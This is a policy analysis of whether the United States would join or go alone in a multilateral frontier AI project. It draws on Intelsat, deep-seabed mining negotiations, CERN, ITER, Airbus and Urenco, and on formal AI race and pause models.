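Under Fearon's theory, discussed earlier, states bargain harder over agreements that will last. Intelsat offers a rough test. Governments reached the interim agreement six months after exploratory talks in Rome. Talks on the permanent agreements began in February 1969 and took 27 months to produce a text, through three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group. The permanent agreements came into force in February 1973, about three years after the January 1970 target set in the 1964 interim agreement.

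Besides the difference in duration, the second negotiation had many more participants, and eighty-five countries founded the permanent organisation. Delay was also less harmful than in Fearon's model, where states get nothing while they argue, because Intelsat kept operating under the interim rules until the new ones took effect. The United States lost nothing by waiting, since the interim rules favoured it, and Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted those rules to last as long as possible.

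The new terms sharply reduced the American role. They capped the US vote at 40%, no matter how much the US used the system, and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979. Every country had one vote in a new assembly that set general policy, but votes on the board that ran the business still depended on use. The American share kept falling as other countries made more calls, and Katkin puts it at 22% in 1999.

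Both sides had foreseen this in 1964. They expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position for a few years in return for a chance to bargain from a stronger one. The Americans cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had already made them by the time they gave up control. Krasner's theory attributes the change to a shift in power. European technology was catching up, but in 1973 Europe still needed American rockets to put communications satellites into geostationary orbit. The growth in membership and the promise to renegotiate therefore probably mattered as well.

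The other main concession was to allow regional systems. The United States had wanted to keep a single network, and in 1965 it had banned the launch from its territory of communications satellites outside Intelsat. The permanent agreements allowed members to set up separate international systems if these would not do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have enforced a refusal. Intelsat approved Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979 and soon afterwards accepted systems for South-East Asia and the Middle East.

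Growth in the market made separate satellite systems easier to afford. According to the Cato Institute's *Lost in Space*, the economic case for Intelsat was that one network would cost less than several. Suppose a satellite system costs $200 million and each of four regions can raise $50 million from its customers. The regions can afford a system only if they share it. If demand grows fivefold and the cost stays the same, each region can raise $250 million, which is enough for its own system. Sharing would still save money, but a region might now pay extra to control its own system.

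The same thing could happen with AI. A middle power that can't justify the cost of training a frontier model today might be able to if its companies expected to earn ten times as much from one. But satellite links became cheaper to provide, whereas Belfield expects the cost of training a frontier model to rise greatly. If training costs grow as fast as revenue, a larger market will not make it easier for a state to train one alone.

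Intelsat's pricing rules also encouraged rivals, because prices were similar on busy and quiet routes. If a call costs $1 to carry on a busy route and $5 on a quiet one, a single price of $2 may cover the total cost, because the busy route carries far more calls. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge $1.50 and still make a profit. Intelsat then has to cut its price and loses the money that paid for the quiet route.

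The largest such challenge came from the United States. In March 1983 a small company called Orion, with no satellites or known customers, began a campaign against Intelsat's monopoly, as Cowhey and Aronson recount in *The Great Satellite Shootout*. President Reagan decided in November 1984 that competing systems were in the national interest. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it, but the American regulator soon approved a competitor.

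Undersea cables weakened Intelsat further. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and by 1996 such cables carried three times as many telephone calls as satellites did between the United States and countries other than Canada and Mexico. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and fewer than twenty of them belonged to Intelsat. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid no national taxes and could not be sued, while its own managers complained that they had to serve every country and reach consensus among more than 140 members before responding to a rival. Donald Wear, then Intelsat's general counsel, argued in *INTELSAT* (1995) that the industry had needed governments when it was new but no longer did.

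Congress passed a law in 2000 that required Intelsat to privatise, and in 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to a private company. Investors bought the company in 2005 for $5 billion. A small treaty body remains to make sure that poor countries keep their service. It has 149 member states, according to ITSO (2026).

Lipscy (2017), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, argues that international institutions change more readily when they face competition from alternatives, using Intelsat as one of his cases. Intelsat's privatisation fits this theory well. The changes of 1973 are harder to explain this way, because Intelsat then had a near-monopoly and its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, was tiny. Members may instead have been responding to systems they expected to be able to build later.

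Intelsat had achieved most of what its founders wanted by the time members drifted away. A shared system that lasts fifteen years can still be worth building, particularly if the early decisions matter most. But Intelsat's history gives little support to the idea that growing profits hold a project together. As the business grew, the larger members found alternatives, and when the Cold War ended, the United States lost its political reason for keeping the others in.

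### How AI differs from satellites

An AI project would involve far larger sums than Intelsat did. Intelsat's first system cost about $2 billion in today's money, and Belfield projects that a single AI training run will cost five to fifty times as much. Finance ministries could approve joining Intelsat without much debate, but they would have to examine an AI project more closely. Intelsat's members also never had to agree on how to divide gains as large as those AI might bring. Their history therefore can't confirm the "small share" argument, even though they quickly agreed on terms that favoured the leading state.

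Military use was also easier to separate from commercial use. The permanent agreements barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes, and armed forces built their own networks for secret messages. The United States could share satellites with its allies without sharing the rockets. The closest equivalent for a frontier model might be to let members use it while the United States kept the weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it. This would protect the technology better, but members would depend on a system that Washington could switch off.

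Export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military programmes. Forethought accepts that such obstacles would be greater for AI and suggests giving full technical access only to a few close allies.

The US government had more control over the satellite industry in 1962 than it has over the AI industry today. The armed forces and NASA had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the government owned the only rockets available to launch satellites. AT&T had launched an experimental satellite that July but had no commercial satellite business, so Congress could assign the future market to a new company without taking anything away from an existing one. American AI companies, by contrast, already have products and customers they could lose.

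Whether the United States expects its lead to grow or shrink may matter even more. In 1964 it agreed to give up later influence because it thought it would lose that influence anyway. If American officials expect AI to speed up its own development and widen their lead, they will see a promise to renegotiate in five years as a large concession. The allies accepted a minority position in Intelsat because they expected to grow stronger. They would have less reason to accept a temporary AI arrangement if they expected to be weaker when it ended.

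The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. No ally supplied Comsat with anything as hard to replace as TSMC's chips or ASML's machines. Forethought expects this dependence to make a joint project more attractive to Washington and to get the allies better terms. It also concedes that the talks went so fast partly because the balance of power in 1964 was one-sided. A government that refused to join Intelsat would mainly have withheld its own telephone traffic, so it had far less to bargain with than the Netherlands has today with ASML.

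## What happened in other joint projects when large profits were expected, and when they were not?

Intelsat's members could expect a reasonable return on their capital but not a fortune. In the 1970s, many people did expect a fortune from metals on the deep ocean floor, and governments negotiated rules for mining them at the United Nations. The United States and several allies rejected the resulting rules in 1982. Most industrial countries accepted a much weaker version in the 1990s, when commercial mining looked decades away. Large expected profits may therefore have made agreement harder, but attitudes to markets and relations between East and West had also changed.

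### The rush for manganese nodules

Manganese nodules are lumps of rock, mostly 5 to 10 centimetres across, that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. They lie loose on the seabed at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres, and many are too far from land for any country to own. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating this part of the seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and creating an international agency to run it.

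A seabed mining test in 1970 prompted several multinational consortia to invest hundreds of millions of dollars over the decade, according to *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean* (Carboex, 2024). *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries* (Löf, Ericsson and Löf, 2022) explains that oil companies had large profits to invest after the price shocks, and industrial countries worried about their supplies of metal from former colonies. In 1977 John Mero, a leading promoter of seabed mining, predicted full-scale production within five to ten years.

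Some of the optimism came from a CIA cover story. In 1974 the agency raised parts of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor and disguised the operation as a mining venture by the billionaire Howard Hughes. Löf and colleagues note that seabed mining looked more credible because a private investor seemed willing to spend over $300 million on it. The press exposed the cover story in 1975, but the operation had shown that heavy equipment could work at such depths.

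### How the Convention would have divided the proceeds

The talks took fourteen years, according to New Zealand's delegate at the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994). They also covered fishing, navigation and pollution, and produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI created an International Seabed Authority and a company called the Enterprise, which would mine alongside private and state ventures, as Multinational Monitor (1982) reported.

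A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the company didn't know which half it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse, but it had to explore both.

The company would also pay the Authority. Under one option it paid a small charge on the metal it produced, plus a share of its profit from mining. That share rose with the company's return on the money it had invested:

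| Part of the year's mining profit | Authority's share until the company recovers its investment | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Return up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Return between 10% and 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Return above 20% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose a company has already recovered its $1 billion investment and makes $250 million this year. The Authority takes 40% of the first $100 million, 50% of the next $100 million and 70% of the last $50 million, for a total of $125 million, or half the profit. If the company makes only $50 million, the Authority takes $20 million, or 40%. The rest of the world would thus get a larger percentage when profits are larger, whereas the "small share" argument implies that weaker parties would accept a smaller percentage.

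Part XI also required companies to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it couldn't buy such technology on the open market. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

### The American refusal

Three American presidents had negotiated over these rules before Ronald Reagan's administration began a review in early 1981. The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he said that the countries voting against or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's output. He objected that Part XI would deter mining, force companies to hand over technology, give the United States too little say and allow amendments to bind it without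 its consent. Britain also refused to accept the seabed terms (Hansard, 1982).

Expected profit does not explain this refusal well. Reagan conceded in the same statement that markets did not justify seabed mining and that nobody knew when they would. In *Comment*, Carlyle Maw (1983), a former legal adviser to the State Department, went further and said he thought the experts agreed that mining would not be profitable for the foreseeable future. In his view the mining industry had still got its way, although the administration had no objection to sixteen of the Convention's seventeen parts.

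However, the United States lost little by refusing to join. Maw argued that a country outside the Convention would keep the navigation rights it already had under customary law. The United States could therefore stay out and still have much of what it valued most. It also avoided setting a precedent for compulsory technology transfer and kept its freedom to mine if prices ever rose.

Reagan may have objected to more than the treaty's seabed mining terms. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary entry of 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The Heritage Foundation campaigns against the treaty, but the entry is hard to dismiss. If Reagan meant it, no change to the division of profits would have persuaded him to sign.

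### The 1994 rewrite

Metal prices then went into a long decline, and the consortia gave up. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks to bring the industrial countries in. After fifteen meetings, governments settled on the text in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which gave the industrial countries most of what they wanted:

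| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if it can't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or forms joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states must finance it | No duty to finance it |
| Production | Limits protect mines on land | No limits, but restrictions on subsidies |
| Payments | A fixed scale | Rates similar to those for mining on land, with details to follow |
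| Later amendments | Could bind a state that objected | The Assembly can no longer call the review conference that had this power |

The new rules also protected the largest economies. The Authority's governing council has 36 seats, four of them for major consumers of the metals. Any three of those four members can block a decision. The agreement offered one of the four seats to the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. The five biggest contributors sit on a finance committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions. That committee advises on how to share the proceeds of mining, and it needs consensus on substantive matters, so any one of the five can hold up its advice.

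Governments agreed only on principles and left the division of the money until mining was about to begin. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, an official account of the talks, explains that negotiators thought it "neither necessary nor prudent" to write detailed new rules on payments, production limits or compensation. The hardest questions in the last months concerned voting in the council and the powers of the Enterprise. Low expected profits helped mainly by letting governments postpone the argument about money. The founders of an AI project would find it harder to postpone that argument, because companies already earn large revenues from frontier models.

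The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with Russia among seven abstentions, according to *United Nations* (1994), a reprint of the text. The United States, the leading economy, signed it, but two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty and the Senate has never approved this one. The country stayed out even though little money was at stake and the terms had been rewritten largely to suit it.

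### Lower profits or a change of ideas?

Officials gave several reasons for the change. According to the United Nations account, Pérez de Cuéllar noted in 1990 that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. He also pointed to a shift towards market economics and a new spirit of international cooperation. Kenya's delegate gave a similar list in 1994. The General Assembly's resolution refers to "a growing reliance on market principles" and does not mention lower profits, although the agreement acknowledges the long delay in mining.

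Ideas and politics explain the timing better than poor mining prospects do. Prospects were already poor in 1982, and metal prices stayed low for most of the decade, but serious talks began only in 1990, months after the fall of the Berlin Wall. If poor prospects had been enough, governments could have reached a deal years earlier.

A new faith in markets only partly explains why developing countries gave up so much. Many had already ratified the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which promised finance and technology. If the first seabed mines had been about to open, those promises would have been worth real money, and developing countries would have found them much harder to give up.

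A deadline also helped. In November 1993 the sixtieth country ratified the Convention, so it would take effect a year later whether or not anyone had fixed Part XI. Kenya's delegate said that only one developed industrial country had ratified by then. Without a new deal, developing countries would have had to launch the Authority with little money from rich countries. Most likely, market ideas determined which terms governments would accept, and poor prospects meant that governments lost little by conceding them. Since both changes came before 1994, we can't tell from this episode how much each contributed.

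### Washington licenses its own miners

Interest in the seabed has since revived, because batteries use cobalt and nickel. Löf and colleagues cite forecasts that the world will need 2.4 to 4.7 times as much cobalt in 2040 as in 2020. In 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru invoked a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

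In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for seabed mining permits in American and international waters, according to E&E News' *US advances toward approving mining in international waters*. The government relies on a 1980 US law that predates the Convention by two years. Before the order, the United States had mostly followed the Convention's guidelines without joining it, according to Eos' *Trump Administration to Speed Up Permitting for Deep Sea Mining*. In January 2026 the United States merged the reviews for exploration and commercial mining into one, which might let it launch the industry unilaterally, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).

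The first beneficiary is likely to be The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that hopes to begin mining in the Pacific in 2027. US officials certified its exploration application, and conservation groups sued over the decision in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a ruling on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). About 40 countries want a moratorium on deep-sea mining (Duran, *TMC Clears US Permit Hurdle Amid Deep-Sea Mining Debate*, 2026).

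The profits from deep-seabed mining are still speculative. Löf and colleagues found in 2022 that studies often projected only marginal returns, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. The United States appears to be a leading state going alone once the expected gains have grown, but it mainly wants a secure supply of critical minerals, so strategic value may matter more than money in this case.

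The Metals Company had worked through the Authority, with Nauru as its sponsor. When a government outside the Convention offered a faster route, the company took it. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if developers could move to a country that had not signed.

### CERN and ITER: sharing knowledge and contracts

Even a project that makes no profit can have something to divide, because its members' companies want the contracts. The European Space Agency follows a principle called *juste retour*, or fair return, under which a country's companies should receive work roughly in proportion to what the country pays.

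Suppose two countries each pay half the cost of a project that needs ten components. The cheapest supplier of each component would charge $100 million, and eight of those suppliers are in the first country. To give each country five contracts, the project must move three to the second country. If companies there charge 30% more for them, the total rises from $1 billion to $1.09 billion. The second country may accept the extra cost in return for the jobs and skills.

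CERN keeps this cost low. Twelve European states signed its convention in July 1953, about eighteen months after formal talks began. Members contribute in proportion to national income, and CERN does no military work and publishes its results. In 1993 it released the World Wide Web's software to the public and gave up any claim to royalties. CERN normally buys from the cheapest qualified bidder. But if a company from a country that has received too little work bids within 20% of the lowest price, it can win the contract by matching that price. CERN then pays no more, though the original low bidder may not bid next time.

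ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has a much more expensive way of dividing its work. Fusion might one day supply electricity, but no member expects to sell any from ITER. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan backed a joint fusion project in 1985, but China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States did not sign the agreement to build ITER until 2006.

The EU, as host, pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9% each. Every member can use the technology the project generates, so each gets all the knowledge for a fraction of the cost.

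ITER's members still fought over the reactor's site, which they could not share. The EU and Japan each wanted to host the reactor, and the dispute delayed the project until 2005. Japan gave way in return for more staff posts than its contribution warranted, extra contracts, and European money for fusion research in Japan.

ITER's members contribute mostly components instead of cash, so that their own industries learn to make them. Six members manufactured superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the reactor vessel between them, and some sections needed repairs because their edges did not match well enough to weld. In 2006 the members hoped to start experiments in 2016, but they are now scheduled for 2034. Novel engineering, safety reviews and the pandemic caused part of the delay.

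*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites CERN, ITER and Airbus as precedents and suggests that members of an AI project could contribute in kind. In-kind contributions worked poorly at ITER. Governments could contribute chips with less trouble, because chips are more interchangeable than reactor parts, but having different countries build different parts of one model could repeat ITER's problems. The article does call for faster decisions than some earlier projects managed.

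### Airbus and Urenco: businesses with few owners

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner that could compete with American ones. Britain's government withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the airliner would sell, though a British company stayed on to make the wings. France and West Germany each took half of Airbus when they founded it in 1970, and Spain joined with about 4% the next year. In 1979, after orders had picked up, the state-owned British Aerospace bought a 20% share.

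Better commercial prospects helped bring Britain back into Airbus, as we would expect if larger expected profits make states more willing to join. Britain's alternatives had also improved, since it could have made wings for Boeing instead. Joining Airbus still looked better, partly because it came with a share of the ownership.

Governments lent Airbus much of its development money and recovered it from sales. Each partner made parts roughly in proportion to its shareholding, which gave it a reason to overcharge. If a partner with 20% of the shares charged $10 million more for a set of wings, it gained $10 million as a supplier and lost only $2 million as an owner. The partners combined their operations in a single company in 2001, partly to stop this. The company remained divided along national lines, and in 2006 wiring from Hamburg did not fit the new A380 because German and French engineers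 were using different versions of the same design software. The aircraft arrived about two years late, and the company expected to lose around €5 billion in profit. Even so, Airbus had been delivering more airliners than Boeing since 2003.

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its founding treaty in March 1970, less than two years after talks began. They expected demand for nuclear fuel to grow and wanted to depend less on the United States, then the main supplier. Each country took a one-third share, and each government could veto transfers of the technology, which can also produce material for bombs.

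The partners at first built pilot plants with three national designs of centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, so they paid for much of the same research three times. They also failed to keep the technology secret. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons. Urenco has nevertheless been profitable for decades. An AI project with valuable model weights would face the same risk of theft, and the risk would grow with each partner that had full access.

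### Comparing the cases

| Project | Profit expected at the time | Members | Time to agreement | How members divide returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, 1982 | High in the 1970s, doubtful by 1982 | 130 states voted for it | 14 years | Fixed scale of payments to the Authority | The United States and several allies refused |
| Seabed, 1994 | Low and distant | 121 states voted for it | 4 years | Principles only | Most industrial states joined, but not the United States |
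| CERN | None | 12 | About 18 months | Open results, some balancing of contracts | Leading physics laboratory |
| ITER | Distant | 7 | 21 years | Shared knowledge, components made by members | Many years late |
| Airbus | Commercial but uncertain | 2, later 4 | About 3 years | By shareholding, with work to match | Overtook Boeing |
| Urenco | Substantial | 3 | Under 2 years | Equal thirds | Profitable, but lost its secrets |

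Expected profit does not predict how quickly these governments agreed. Urenco's founders expected to make money and CERN's did not, but both groups agreed about equally fast. ITER offered almost nothing to sell and took the longest to agree on. The number of members predicts speed a little better, since two or three governments agreed much faster than more than a hundred did. However, having twelve members did not slow CERN's talks or its construction.

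Six agreements are too few to show whether large expected profits make states more willing to join, and these six were hand-picked. People cite CERN and Airbus as precedents because they succeeded, while projects that failed in negotiation rarely become well known. The agreements differ in military value and number of parties as well as in expected profit. Urenco, for example, handled the most dangerous technology, but its three founders were close allies, whereas ITER brought together rivals.

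Airbus and Urenco, the two commercial successes, also began without the United States, the leading state. Their founding countries were trying to reduce American dominance and would have struggled to do so separately. The two projects are better precedents for a group of middle powers building a frontier model together than for a project in which the United States would have to share a lead it already holds.

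## Would the leading country join or go alone?

If the United States joined a multilateral AI project, it would agree to share gains it might capture alone. In Forethought's 2026 plan, William MacAskill explains why it might join anyway, and Belfield gives similar reasons when he argues for a US-led partnership with allies and companies.

### What partners could offer

Both authors start with cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks a government might struggle politically to spend that much on one project. Belfield adds that lenders might charge less interest if several governments borrowed the money, because the risk would be spread more widely.

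Partners who help pay for a project will also want part of the profits. Suppose they pay 48% of a $1 trillion project and receive 48% of what it earns. If the project earns $1.2 trillion, the United States saves $480 billion and gives up $576 billion, so it is $96 billion worse off than if it had paid for everything. If the project earns $10 trillion, the United States is $4.3 trillion worse off. Cost-sharing becomes a worse deal for the United States as expected profits rise, unless it can't raise the money alone or wants others to bear part of the loss if the project fails.

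Partners also have skilled researchers. MacAskill suggests that foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. He thinks the best American researchers might also prefer an international project to a national one, and might accept stricter security rules to work on it.

Chips are probably the strongest reason to share. Partners could expand production, promise the United States first claim on the most advanced chips, and refuse to supply its rivals. But the United States can get some of this without a joint project. The Netherlands already limits ASML's exports to China at American urging, though it has no share in American AI companies.

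Belfield also expects a joint project to look more legitimate, which could make the United States safer. China might fear that an American president could secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. If the president first had to persuade several allies, China would have less to fear and less reason to respond with sabotage or force. MacAskill adds that partners would act as a check on any one person or group gaining too much power. Such checks would benefit Americans in general, but they would also restrain the leaders who decide whether to join.

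Neither author lists larger markets as a reason to share. American companies already sell to most of the likely members, so access to those markets matters mainly because allies could take it away.

Belfield weighs these benefits against the risks of deadlock and espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield would therefore keep the computers in the United States under American security, and he expects Washington to consult its partners but make the final decisions. MacAskill would give the partners more control, with half the data centres abroad and the leaders of every founding member able to shut them all down.

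### What allies could threaten

MacAskill also lists threats that might persuade the United States not to go alone, such as a Dutch threat to stop exports of ASML's lithography machines. But most of those machines go to chipmakers in Asia, so the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan and South Korea to hurt the United States. Machines already in use could keep making chips for some time. Washington could also retaliate, since the light sources for ASML's most advanced machines come from San Diego.

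Taiwan could do damage much faster by halting deliveries of TSMC's chips, but it relies on American help to deter a Chinese attack. Belfield notes that other East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that Britain or France could fill that role. These governments are unlikely to risk American protection for a seat on the board of an AI project. A threat from Japan or Taiwan to supply China instead would be even less credible.

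European countries could close their markets to American AI, but they would risk losing the roughly $1 trillion a year that AI would bring them in the IMF paper's high scenario. American suppliers would lose only what Europeans pay them. A tax on American models, or a rule that public bodies must buy from the joint project, would cost Europe less than closing its markets and would therefore be a more credible threat.

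Allies could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects, although some researchers would probably emigrate for good. The allies could build a rival model, but that would take years.

MacAskill mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. Among the eight countries he would invite to found the project with the United States, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and its missiles are American. China could threaten force more credibly, but the United States might respond by negotiating with China, which would not require it to share anything with invited countries such as the Netherlands.

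The allies' threats would be more credible if they made them together, and MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. He also argues that the threats needn't be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions and so would give up little. That is true of Belfield's version, but under MacAskill's own plan the United States would give up the power to deploy a model without its partners' consent, as well as nearly half the profits. If American leaders expected AGI to transform the world, they might consider that an enormous concession.

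### Electricity or an intelligence explosion?

MacAskill compares two views of AI that American leaders might hold. In the first, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet, and sharing costs is a relatively important reason to cooperate. In the second, they take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Algorithms might then become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the economy might start doubling every year.

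He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second scenario because the United States would expect much larger gains and so accept much larger costs. Its allies might also take drastic steps to avoid being left behind. But he thinks the first scenario is more likely to occur.

It is at least as plausible that large expected gains would lead the leading country to stay out of a joint project, because a government that would pay almost anything for AGI would also be willing to pay for it alone. Winter-Levy expects that if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of cheaper ones, the United States will have both the incentive and the ability to restrict access. National security agencies would press it to do so. The American atomic bomb project is a precedent. Belfield recounts that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to it, and that the United States denied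 them access to the bomb after the war.

An intelligence explosion would also weaken some of the allies' threats. Withholding lithography machines or building a rival model might take years to have much effect, and by then the United States might already have AGI. The allies would be more desperate, and they could still stop chip deliveries or use force, but these are the most dangerous options for the allies themselves.

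Believing in an intelligence explosion should therefore make U.S. leaders more willing to share mainly if they also believe that going alone is dangerous. Formal models of AI races show how great that danger might need to be.

### The basic race model

Much of this work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

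A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e*, which the authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If *n* teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*safety* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Fewer teams also means less risk in this case, which is an argument for merging them into a joint project.

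Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. In the example with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a team with a narrow lead takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

The model fixes the value of winning at 1, but a larger prize can change *e*. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing is then half as good as winning, so *e* is 0.5 and two teams with *μ* = 1 take no risks. If winning becomes worth 20 and losing is still worth 1, *e* rises to 0.95 and the chance of disaster rises to 47%. If the value of losing also rises tenfold, the risk stays at zero. A larger prize therefore adds more danger when the winner keeps it than when the loser also benefits.

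*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar incentive for companies. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger. In one illustrative scenario, three racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. The companies would slow down just as much without a limit if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. Members of a joint project who shared all their results would have little reason to race one another, though they might still race a country outside the project.

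### When joining beats racing

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of hardware guarantees, ask when a state would rather sign a treaty than race. They set the value of cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *p* is the state's chance of winning and *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, the state prefers the treaty when

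*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so the state should sign unless its chance of winning is above 74%. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before a state should sign.

| Chance of winning | Winning worth 1.5 times cooperation | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
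| 50% | Any risk | Any risk | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 75% | 88% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% | 79% | 89% |

Even a state that was certain to win would prefer the treaty if the risk exceeded 1 − 1/*W*. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Aarne and Petrie consider a *W* of up to 1.5 reasonable, assuming that states care less about extra power once they are secure. A state that valued every extra resource equally might put *W* between 2 and 10. Concessions from the trailing country would lower the thresholds in the table. For example, with *W* = 2 and an 80% chance of winning, concessions that raise the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to 1.5 lower its threshold from 38% to 6%.

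The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than the formula implies.

### A numerical case for the United States

The value of winning, *W*, combines the size of the prize with what a state already has. To separate them, let *G* be the prize as a multiple of everything the United States has now. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning the whole prize if it goes alone, and would receive 52% under Forethought's plan. Going alone carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything, while the joint project carries a 5% risk. If another country wins and there is no catastrophe, the United States keeps what it has. If it values wealth in proportion to its amount, its two options are worth

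*alone* = 0.8 × (1 + 0.8*G*)

*joint project* = 0.95 × (1 + 0.52*G*)

| Prize, as a multiple of present wealth | Going alone | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 64.8 | 50.4 |

The United States joins when the expected gains are small, because it cares most about protecting what it already has. When they are large, it goes alone, because an 80% chance of getting all the gains is worth more than a safer 52% share. This supports the view that a leading country expecting enormous gains has the most reason to keep them for itself.

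If the risk from going alone is above 38%, rather than the original 20%, the joint project is better however large the prize is. MacAskill's conclusion could therefore be right if leaders who came to expect an intelligence explosion also became much more afraid of one. Even at 20% risk, the United States prefers the joint project in every row of the table if value rises with the square root of wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last.

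But if the joint project is no safer than an American one, the United States goes alone in every row. An allied project would still face competition from China, so it might not be much safer. Belfield expects the allies' chipmakers and researchers to give the project a clear lead, and so more time for safety work. But the United States already has most of the world's AI compute, so allies might add little to its lead unless they would otherwise withhold chips.

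*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this would be a mistake, because states may overestimate the benefits of winning, and one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too.

### Pausing is easier for a leader than sharing

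*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause until development is safe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all case, losing without one is worth 0. A catastrophe carries a penalty of *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

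If two equally capable states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 82% when states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Breaking the pause is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above 1.6, so a state should keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It should pause while its rival races only if *C* is above 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

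A larger prize makes a pause harder to sustain in this model because *C* is measured relative to the value of winning. Suppose *C* is 5, so two states that trust each other can both pause. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and a catastrophe would be just as bad, *C* falls to 0.5 and both states race.

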